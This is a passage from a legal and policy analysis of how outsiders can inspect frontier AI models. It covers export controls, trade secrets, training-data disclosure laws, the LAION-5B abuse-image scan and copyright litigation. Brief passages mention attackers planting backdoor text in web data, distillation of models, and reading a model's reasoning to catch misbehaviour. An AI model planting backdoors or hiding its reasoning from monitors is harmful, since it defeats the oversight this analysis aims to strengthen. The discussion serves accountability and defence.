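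Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to strike down the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority and that the models count as "informational materials", which the law on economic sanctions protects from some government restrictions. The court may never decide these questions now that the models are available again.

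Commerce can therefore still threaten to send another such letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary model-testing process that the president set up in June.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

When someone in London sends a prompt to an American model, the weights stay on the company's servers and only text crosses the border. If this counts as an export, BIS can require a licence for even the most limited black-box test by a foreigner. Otherwise, the June letter went beyond what the regulations allow for ordinary users.

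BIS has long taken the second view of similar services. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated the use of software over the internet as outside the regulations, as long as the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied heavily on these opinions and that the opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds more support in a 2016 rule, in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The essay also notes that BIS doesn't count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

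In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items from abroad. Critics of the June letter argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. This is one of their weaker arguments, because legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt, and the bill is still pending.

The June letter treated API access as a release of the model. The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will defend this by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this to Claude. But distillation produces an imitation and doesn't reveal the original's weights. Because it requires so many queries, it might justify restricting bulk users, but not barring an engineer in Toronto from asking a single question.

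Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. If a model gives a foreigner instructions for building a hacking tool that the regulations control, the instructions may themselves be technology, and the foreigner has plainly received them. This argument could support controls on specific dangerous answers, but it can't easily support requiring a licence for every prompt, since most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. The letter also named the two models without identifying any kind of output or any controlled item that the outputs would help someone build.

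BIS took a more conventional approach in its November rule, which concerns Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to such a data centre, or to keep them there once it starts serving these customers on a large scale. Because the requirement applies to the chips themselves, BIS didn't need to treat a customer's remote use of them as an export.

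Under current law, the stronger argument is that remote use isn't an export. But a company that ignores a letter from the Commerce Department risks heavy penalties if a court later disagrees, so it will probably comply first and argue afterwards, as Anthropic did.

### Four ways to show a model to an outsider

The table shows whether an American company would likely need permission to let outsiders examine a powerful, unclassified model in December 2026, and what would change if Commerce sent the company a letter like the one of 12 June. Sanctions and embargoes can still require permission for some people and countries.

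| What the company does | Is it an export? | Licence needed now? | With a letter like June's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the weights publicly | Not once they are published | No | Unclear for the first release |
| Lets someone abroad use a paid API | Probably not | Usually no | Yes, on the government's reading |
| Hosts a foreign evaluator in its US laboratory | Yes, if the evaluator sees technology or source code | Usually no | Yes |
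| Sends the weights privately to a foreign auditor | Yes | Usually no | Yes |

Weights on a public website count as published as long as anyone may pass them on. The regulations then no longer apply, and anyone can download the weights, including a foreign military laboratory. A licence that banned redistribution could bring them back under the regulations. It is less certain whether Commerce could stop the first release with a letter. The regulations cover the weights until the company publishes them, but an order not to publish would invite a legal challenge like Bernstein's.

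An evaluator who pays for API access is like a cloud customer, so BIS's old advisory opinions should apply. They are less helpful for deeper access. With the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe, an evaluator in London could read a model's activations and gradients without ever receiving the weights. BIS might consider the activations and gradients "technology" because they reveal how the model works. The most recent of its three opinions dates from 2014, long before anyone offered that kind of access to a language model.

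Whether a company makes a release to a foreign evaluator inside its laboratory depends on what the evaluator does there. Reading the training code counts as a release, and so does discussing unpublished training methods with engineers if those methods count as technology. Typing prompts probably does not. The Harvard essay says that access to the weights is probably a release too. Releases to a foreign evaluator are deemed exports, but now that entry 4E091 is gone, most weights are probably EAR99, so the company usually won't need a licence for them. It still has to check the evaluator's nationality and whether anything else they will see is on the control list. Showing the evaluator code and internal documents therefore creates more legal work than letting them test the model.

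If the company emails the weights to an auditor in Paris, it has clearly made an export. The auditor has presumably promised to keep them secret, so the weights aren't published. Under Part 734, sending strongly encrypted technology abroad isn't an export if the sender meets certain conditions. But giving someone the key requires the same permission as giving them the technology, and the auditor can't examine the weights without decrypting them.

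Publishing a model can therefore be legally easier than showing it to one trusted inspector. In mid-June, Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian employee use Fable 5. If it had published the weights before the letter arrived, the regulations would not have covered them, and anyone in Canada, China or Russia could have run the model.

The exclusion for published information makes sense for knowledge that is already widespread, because restricting it would burden Americans without keeping anything from foreigners. It works badly for a new model, because the company chooses whether the weights become public. The rule on sharing with researchers is also odd, because it may let a company send its weights to foreign scientists without this counting as an export, but only if the company intends to publish them later.

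Export controls normally hinder inspectors little, because few exchanges need a licence. But the Commerce Department can change the rules for one company in an afternoon, so a developer planning a three-month audit with a foreign team can't be sure that the team will be allowed to finish. This gives the developer a reason to prefer American evaluators. Even cooperation with allied governments is uncertain. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the administration's unpublished testing framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

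### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

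The draft settles the question the June letter left open. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers overseas, but not to let foreigners use the model through a website, app or API. A foreign evaluator could therefore run black-box tests without a Chinese export licence.

China's exemption for open-source technology appears narrower than the American one. It covers technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports of listed technology would still need a license, though the process would be simplified. If these rules apply to model weights, a company like Z.ai might need the government's approval before first publishing a restricted model, whereas an American company can normally publish without approval.

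Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so outsiders would lose a lot if Beijing used that power often. If Chinese companies offered their next models only through an API, foreign inspectors would not have white-box access to them.

### What controls can do once weights are public

Export controls cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because a model cannot run without hardware.

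But chip controls are much better at limiting who can train a large model than who can use a published one. The November rule applies when a data centre gives companies from China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Ai2 used more chips than that to train Olmo 3, so the rule could affect a project of that size. But the smallest version of GLM-5.3 would fit in the memory of three H100s, so a hacker who rented enough chips to run it would be far below the limit.

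American export law also does little to restrict weights that Chinese companies publish. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on these models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. But the concern is mostly about models entering the United States, and export controls govern what leaves it. Copies on American websites are technically items in the United States, but they are also published. The government would probably need sanctions or import restrictions to stop Americans from using them. Unless it exempted researchers, those measures would also stop Americans from inspecting the models.

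Export controls could be more effective before a model is published. BIS could add the most dangerous models to its exceptions for encryption software and gun files, which would require developers to get permission before posting the models' weights. An essay in Just Security warns that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, destroying the open access that makes these models useful. It adds that the controls would do little to prevent misuse inside the United States.

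A licence requirement in one country would also delay the spread of a capability only until a developer elsewhere published a model that had it. Chinese open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so stopping an American company from publishing its weights would probably gain little time, and it would leave users who want open weights with Chinese models. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues more broadly that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

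The delay could be longer if the United States and China both refused to license the same kinds of models. China's draft might give its government a way to refuse such licenses. The United States would first have to narrow its exclusion for published information, and then defend the change in court.

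## Trade secrets

A developer that is legally free to show its files to outsiders can still refuse for commercial reasons, often by saying that the files contain trade secrets. The law protects companies well against people who steal or leak such secrets, but it doesn't stop a company from showing them to an inspector.

### What the law protects

American federal law and California law define a trade secret in much the same way, as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out this test in a lawsuit over training data. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 requires that people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't easily get it, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that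 whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to protect it.

Under either definition, a combination of public facts can be a trade secret. A developer's list of the websites it trained its model on may qualify, even though anyone can read those websites.

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. Copyright stops people from copying a text, picture or program without permission, but it doesn't protect the facts or ideas in it.

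Publication destroys a trade secret, even if a law forced the company to publish. Rivals who read the information on a public website may use it. But a trade secret remains protected when a company shows it to employees, suppliers or auditors who have promised confidentiality. If an auditor breaks that promise, the company can sue. Trade-secret law therefore gives a developer good reason not to post its data recipe online, but little reason to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

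Trade secret law in both the United States and the EU allows people to work out a secret independently, or by studying a product they obtained lawfully, unless a contract forbids it. If a tester finds through ordinary chat that a model gives instructions for making explosives, the developer can't claim this discovery as its trade secret, even if its own unpublished test report describes the same flaw. But a tester who learned of the flaw only from that report, under a confidentiality agreement, may have to stay silent, so deeper access can leave an inspector less free to speak.

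Governments can require disclosure too. The EU directive doesn't affect laws that make companies reveal trade secrets to the public or to authorities in the public interest. In the United States, the Constitution limits this power by barring the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned health and safety data that Monsanto had given regulators in order to sell pesticides. The Court held that disclosing data submitted under a legal promise of secrecy could be a taking, but that disclosing data submitted after the law changed was not, because Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit the data anyway.

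### Six things a developer might keep secret

A company can label something a trade secret without anyone's approval, and a court usually examines the claim only if there is a lawsuit. So it helps to consider what secrecy is worth to the company separately from what the public loses by it.

| Information | Commercial value of secrecy | Public need for it in judging risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Modest | Moderate, and a rough figure is enough |
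| Data mixture | High | High for the main sources, low for exact proportions |
| Filtering rules | High if they improve quality | High for what the developer removed and why, low for the code |
| Architecture | High if the design is new | Usually low |
| Safety-test results | Usually low | High |
| Known failures | Usually low | High |

A competitor who learns that a model took 10^26 operations to train knows roughly what the training cost, but not how to build the model. The figure helps outsiders guess how capable the model is, and some laws define the models they cover by the computing power used to train them.

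Companies have a much better case for hiding the proportions of their training data than its sources. xAI uses legal texts to show why a developer might hide its sources. Most developers would probably think to get these texts from court websites, but some may also use less obvious sources, such as the legal site Justia or the Government Publishing Office. A rival who learned of these could copy them at once. But the public also has an interest in knowing the sources. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that they can help researchers spot biases, judge whether test questions leaked into training, and assess the risk that someone planted harmful text in the data. Little of this requires knowing the exact proportions, such as whether legal text made up 9% or 11% of the data.

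A company can often disclose information about how it filters training data while keeping the filter itself secret. For example, a company that removes text about biological weapons, as O'Brien and colleagues did, could tell the public what it removed and how well the filter worked.

Disclosing a new architecture may save a rival months of experiments, and outsiders can usually measure what a model does without knowing its design. They would want to know, however, if the design let the model reason without writing its reasoning in words, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it misbehaving.

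A company can lose customers over bad safety results, but that alone doesn't make the results a trade secret. A trade secret has to be valuable because it is kept from people who could profit from using it, such as competitors, and a competitor can't build a better model just by learning that another company's model deceives users. Companies have a stronger claim when the results show which training methods failed, since this could save a competitor from trying them. They also have good reason to keep test questions private, so that nobody trains a model on them. The reason for withholding the details of a new jailbreak is mostly security, and it weakens once the developer has fixed the problem.

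Sometimes the same fact is both commercially valuable and important for judging risk. The clearest example is the evidence Anthropic cut from METR's study of AI-accelerated research. The public needs to know how close AI is to improving itself quickly, but rivals could learn from the same evidence which uses of AI work best. No rewording could have fully informed the public while fully protecting Anthropic's trade secrets.

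### What Anthropic and OpenAI feared

Developers spend heavily on research that a competitor could copy cheaply. Goyal and colleagues note that someone with only API access can work out some characteristics of a model, extract pieces of its training data, or train an imitation on its answers. An evaluator who works inside the company could learn far more.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were worried that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside one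 company could take its secrets to another. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

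Reuters relied on anonymous sources while the talks were still going on, so its report is not good evidence of the final terms. But both companies partly confirmed the report in their replies, acknowledging some control over what evaluators publish.

Companies reasonably fear leaks, but evaluators are only a small part of the risk. Employees know more than any visitor and often move between companies. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it hired xAI staff to get trade secrets, including source code. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the suit for a second time in June, because asking new employees about their past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft. The difficulty of suing a rival after a leak helps explain why companies prefer prevention. But a company that accepts the risk of staff leaving for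 competitors could probably also accept the risk from a much smaller number of evaluators, who can sign stricter agreements.

Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once addresses the risk directly, but because few evaluators are qualified, it could leave companies without enough of them. Having employees watch the evaluators may discourage staff from speaking frankly to them.

### How widely companies apply the label

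Critics suspect that companies call information a trade secret when disclosing it would merely be inconvenient. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, leading to arguments and redactions.

Restrictions on outside inspection can extend well beyond trade secrets, as they did in OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face break-in. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, which covers almost everything in a company's files, whether or not a competitor could profit from it.

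Better figures are available for the drug industry. A 2018 Oregon law makes drug companies report costs, profits and the reasons for large price rises. The state publishes these reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) records that by May 2020 companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. By December 2023 the total had passed 10,500, according to the industry's trade association, and the state had never published any of the information claimed as secret.

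These numbers suggest that companies will use a trade-secret exception freely when it is easy to claim, and that regulators may not challenge them even when the law allows it. The numbers don't prove that the claims were false, because companies often have good reason to hide their costs. Hattingh notes that two newer state laws on the most capable AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also let companies leave trade secrets out of what they must publish.

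### California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which the governor signed in September 2024, has no exception for trade secrets. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data online. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and applies again whenever a developer substantially modifies a system.

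The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, lists twelve things the summary must include:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range, or an estimate for datasets that keep changing
4. the types of data points, meaning the kinds of labels used or, for unlabelled data, its general characteristics
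5. whether the datasets include data protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and why
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection is continuing
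11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defence or national security systems available only to a federal agency.

Developers don't have to publish the data, the code or a list of individual works. But the statute doesn't define "high-level", and the law firm Goodwin (2026) noted in January that nobody had issued guidance on how much detail was enough. A company could answer the first item with "public websites" or with a list of ten thousand sites. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic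 data. The summary also dates the start of data collection to around 2018. With so little detail, a competitor would have trouble copying anything, and an outsider would have nearly as much trouble checking anything.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 to block the law. The next day it posted a short summary that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. It argues that the state might find this inadequate and demand more. The company makes three constitutional claims:

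- **Taking of property.** The sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. Forcing xAI to publish them would destroy their value without compensation.
- **Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things, and consumers care how well a model works, not what is in its datasets.
- **Vagueness.** The law doesn't define a "dataset" or say how detailed a summary must be, so developers can't tell what it requires.

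On the first claim, xAI describes its precautions in detail, including confidentiality agreements and limits on which employees can see which datasets. It also cites a protective order from one of the authors' copyright suits against OpenAI as a sign that courts consider training data secret. The order supports keeping the data off the internet, but OpenAI's arrangement for the authors to inspect data on a secured computer shows that outsiders can examine secret data safely.

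Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had described the industry in general rather than its own secrets. The company hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it had conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap. It was fair to demand more detail from xAI, because courts can let a company describe its secrets in sealed filings, so xAI didn't have to reveal them to the public to prove they existed.

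The speech claim went better for xAI. Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide which product to use, so he applied a less demanding test than xAI wanted. He said that xAI's claim that no consumer could use the information was hard to believe. But the evidence didn't yet show whether the law required more than necessary, and he wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which wasn't enough for an order blocking the law. He also rejected the vagueness claim for the time being, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint.

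xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. By 28 November it had not ruled, as Popular AI reports, and the lower court had paused its own proceedings. Developers still have to post their summaries. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, but the state could probably enforce it under California's law against unfair competition.

In the appeal, California says xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to rivals what data to collect. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports the state, compares the summary to an ingredient label. That comparison works for a summary like OpenAI's, but if California demanded a complete list of sources with the size of each, the list would be closer to a recipe. Judge Danielle Forrest asked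 California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

The same appeals court upheld Oregon's drug-price law in 2025, in the decision that Bernal relied on for much of his speech analysis. It also rejected the drug makers' claim that publishing any trade secret under the law would be an unconstitutional taking. PhRMA (2026), the industry's trade association, has petitioned the Supreme Court to overturn the decision, arguing that under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning drug makers could never bring such claims. The Supreme Court has asked for the federal government's views on whether to take the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. If it takes the case, the precedent supporting AB 2013 could change.

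Timing also affects the property claim. California signed the law before xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, so under *Monsanto* the company can hardly claim it expected secrecy when it released them. It has a better argument about Grok-1 and Grok-2, which came out before the law. Hattingh makes a similar point about the law's reach back to 2022, since a company can't now choose to have stayed out of the market in earlier years, but still expects the property claim to fail because a high-level summary probably doesn't reveal any secret.

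If California accepts vague summaries, xAI loses almost nothing and the public learns very little. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful but would also strengthen xAI's property claim. The court may not be able to settle that claim until California specifies how much detail it wants.

### The EU's template

The EU avoided much of this uncertainty by giving developers a standard template. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The Act's introduction says the summary should be comprehensive but not technically detailed, to protect trade secrets. The European Commission's template, published on 24 July 2025, covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning. The requirement took effect on 2 August, but developers of models already on the market have until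 August 2027 to comply.

| Subject | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | No separate item | Developer, model version, release date in the EU, and any model it builds on |
| Public datasets | Sources or owners | Names of large ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Websites | Sources or owners | Crawler names, behaviour and dates, a description of the sites, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken |
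| Private datasets | Sources or owners, and whether bought or licensed | Whether the developer has licences from rightsholders. Other private datasets by name only if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Size | Number of data points, in ranges | One of three ranges for each type of data |
| Content | Types of data points | Text, images, audio or video, with types of content and languages |
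| Purpose | How datasets further the system's purpose | No separate item |
| Legal status | Whether data is protected or in the public domain | Measures to respect copyright holders' opt-outs |
| People's data | Whether it includes personal or aggregate consumer information | Whether it includes user data, and from which services |
| Processing | Whether and why the developer changed the data | Measures to remove illegal content |
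| Dates | Collection period and first use | Latest collection date, and whether collection continues |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Whether the developer used it, and which AI models produced it |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of data. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

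The template requires the most detail about the sources least worth keeping secret, such as public datasets. Anyone can download a public dataset, so naming it reveals only that the developer used it. A developer has to say that it licensed text from rightsholders, but not which ones or how much it paid. It can also withhold the proportions of its data mixture, the remaining 90% of domains, the individual pages it copied, and the rules it used to select high-quality text.

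The size ranges are so wide that they reveal little. For text, the choices are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Olmo 3, trained on trillions of tokens, falls in the same range as a model trained on 2 billion. Alibaba has already published a much more informative token count for Qwen 3.

The list of domains is much more informative. A few large sites often supply a big share of the text on the web, so the top 10% of domains may account for most of what a developer scraped. Such a list is close to what xAI wants to hide from its competitors. If Justia were among xAI's largest sources for a new model sold in Europe, the EU template would require xAI to name Justia publicly. xAI could then no longer claim in California that its use of Justia was a trade secret.

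California's law requires some disclosures that the EU template doesn't. Its disclosure requirement on processing covers any cleaning of the data, so a developer that removed text about biological weapons should say that it filtered the data and why. The EU template requires a description of measures against illegal content, but a scientific paper that is legal to publish and useful to an attacker may not count as illegal content. Neither requires developers to disclose how well their filters worked.

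Neither summary would show whether a model was trained on a test's questions. The EU list might show that the developer took a lot of text from a site that hosts the questions, but not which pages it took. An inspector would need to search the training data or supervise the developer's search.

The AI Act also lets regulators obtain, in confidence, some of what the public summary omits. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request technical documentation that includes how the developer gathered and filtered its data and how much computing power it used. Officials who receive the documentation have a legal duty to protect trade secrets, so the developer can answer in detail without giving up its secrets.

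## Training data, copyright and privacy

A developer that doesn't mind competitors seeing its training data may still be unable to publish it, because other people own much of the text and some of it is about private individuals. This matters for inspection because inspectors can learn things from the data that they can't learn from the model.

### What inspectors can find in the data

A model trained on illegal images may never reproduce one, so an inspector has to look for them in the dataset.

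Searching the training data is also the most direct way to find out whether a model saw a test in advance. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) introduces a large text dataset and several models trained on it. The researchers left Winogrande, a widely used test of common-sense reasoning, out of one comparison because the test was in their training data.

An attacker can post documents online that would give a model a backdoor, then wait for developers to collect them as training data. Testers can easily miss the backdoor. An inspector with access to the data can search for odd phrases that recur, but may still miss planted text that looks ordinary.

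The data also shows whose work the developer used. Authors and publishers have gone to court to find this out.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2023 an outside researcher found something in a public dataset that nobody could have found by testing models. The dataset, LAION-5B, comes from the nonprofit LAION and lists more than 5 billion images on the web with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Fortune (2023) reported that David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began investigating that September, after another researcher noticed suspicious keywords in the captions.

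Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four methods:

1. **Cryptographic hashes.** A program computes a short code from each file and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. This finds only exact copies.
2. **Perceptual hashes.** Microsoft's PhotoDNA gives similar codes to images that look alike, so it can also find copies that someone has resized or compressed.
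3. **Nearest neighbours.** Starting from images already found, a program looks for the most similar ones in the dataset.
4. **Classifiers.** A trained model estimates whether an image is likely to show abuse.

The hashes can find only images already catalogued. The other two methods turned up new candidates, which outside organisations then checked. The study found more than 3,000 suspected images, and checks confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*. LAION took the dataset offline and released a cleaned version in 2024 with thousands of links removed.

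LAION never distributed the images themselves, because its dataset is a list of links, as Gizmodo explained. But anyone who had downloaded the linked images probably had illegal ones. DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* quotes the study's warning that having such a copy "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images". Possession is a crime in most countries, so an inspector can't safely download an image dataset and look through it.

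Cleaning the list also did not affect copies that people already had or models they had already trained. Fortune reported that the Observatory asked people who had built datasets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them, and wanted platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

### Whether open datasets suffer for what closed ones hide

David Thiel was able to find links to child sexual abuse material in the LAION-5B image dataset because LAION had made the dataset public. He scanned no other dataset, so other public ones may contain similar material, and outsiders can't scan private ones.

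Kandpal and colleagues report that the Pile, an open text dataset from EleutherAI, was subject to takedown demands under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that lets copyright owners ask hosts to remove material. The dataset has since gone offline, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

OpenAI has avoided such trouble by revealing very little. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on disclosure, gives the company one point out of 20 in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* for information about the data behind its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI earned the point by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. It did not disclose the dataset's size or largest sources, or name any outsider with access to the data. OpenAI says it filters out sexual material involving minors, but outsiders cannot check how well the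 filters work.

After what happened to LAION and the Pile, developers will reasonably conclude that publishing data is risky. Still, the LAION study led to a cleaner dataset, and outsiders can't do the same for a secret one. Regulators could reduce the unfairness to developers who publish their data by requiring the same scan of closed datasets. Hash matching doesn't require publication, since a child-protection organisation could supply the hashes and supervise the search on the developer's own computers.

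### Tracing a model's words to its data

Even a published text dataset is too large to read, so inspectors need tools for searching it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool from Ai2 that takes a model's answer and finds the parts that appear word for word in its training data. For OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family as Olmo 3, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

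1. **Find the matches.** The tool looks for the longest passages of the answer that appear verbatim in the data. An average answer of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible passages, too many to look up separately. Ai2 therefore sorted every position in the data in advance by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. For each starting point in the answer, the tool finds where the rest of the answer would belong in that order. The longest match is always with one of the two neighbouring entries, so it needs only one search per starting point.
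2. **Keep the unusual ones.** It multiplies the frequencies of a passage's tokens together and keeps the passages with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps one passage for every 20 tokens, or 23 for an average answer.
3. **Fetch the sources.** It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. **Merge overlaps.** It joins overlapping passages and combines excerpts from the same document.
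5. **Rank the documents** by how relevant they are to the question and answer.

The first three steps, which need the most computing, take about 4.5 seconds.

In one example, OLMo generated the statement that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool found web pages with the same words, so a user could judge whether they were reliable. In another, OLMo solved a competition mathematics problem, and one line of its calculation appeared in the training data. The model may have reproduced that line instead of working it out, which is hard to tell from a correct answer alone.

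But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as proof that the document caused the answer, since the model might have written the same sentence without that document. Some methods estimate how much each training example influenced an answer, but they need too much computing power for datasets this large.

The tool also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a rival method, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents share.

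Liu and colleagues say the tool can work for any model if the company running the model has the full training data. A closed developer could therefore let inspectors use the tool without publishing the dataset, though they would see excerpts from the sources.

### How copyright limits disclosure

A developer that publishes its training text distributes a copy of every document in it, and normally needs permission from each document's copyright owner. *The German Commons* (2025) says that republishing web text in a dataset without consent infringes copyright, and that nobody can realistically get consent from everyone who writes on the web.

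Publishing training data can be illegal even where training on it is legal. An exception in EU copyright law lets people copy public web pages for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. The exception covers copying for analysis, but it doesn't let a developer post the copies online for anyone to download.

A dataset's open licence can give the false impression of permission to use the documents in it. Kandpal and colleagues point out that several large web datasets, including Ai2's Dolma, carry an open licence that covers only the collection. The people who wrote the documents still hold the copyrights, and the dataset's licence does not give permission on their behalf.

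LAION published links to the works in its datasets instead of distributing copies. But pages change and disappear, so two people who follow the same links a year apart will get different data. An inspector who needs to know exactly what a model was trained on has to examine the developer's own copy.

A developer can legally publish a list of its sources without copying anything, but copyright owners can use the list against it in court.

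### The case against Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over books it had used to train Claude. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

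Anthropic argued that its copying was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the ones Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

The authors didn't claim that Claude had given anyone copies of their books, so testing Claude could not have proved their case. They needed to know what Anthropic had downloaded and from where. The company's files recorded much of this. Most file names in one pirated collection identified the book, and the two larger collections came with catalogues of titles and authors.

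Secrecy also hurt Anthropic's defense. The company handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of its training data, then took it back. When it argued that it had needed the pirated copies for training, Alsup pointed out that it had resisted showing which copies it had used, and he held the gaps in the evidence against it.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and a new judge gave final approval in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. The administrators expected to send the first payments by 15 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026).

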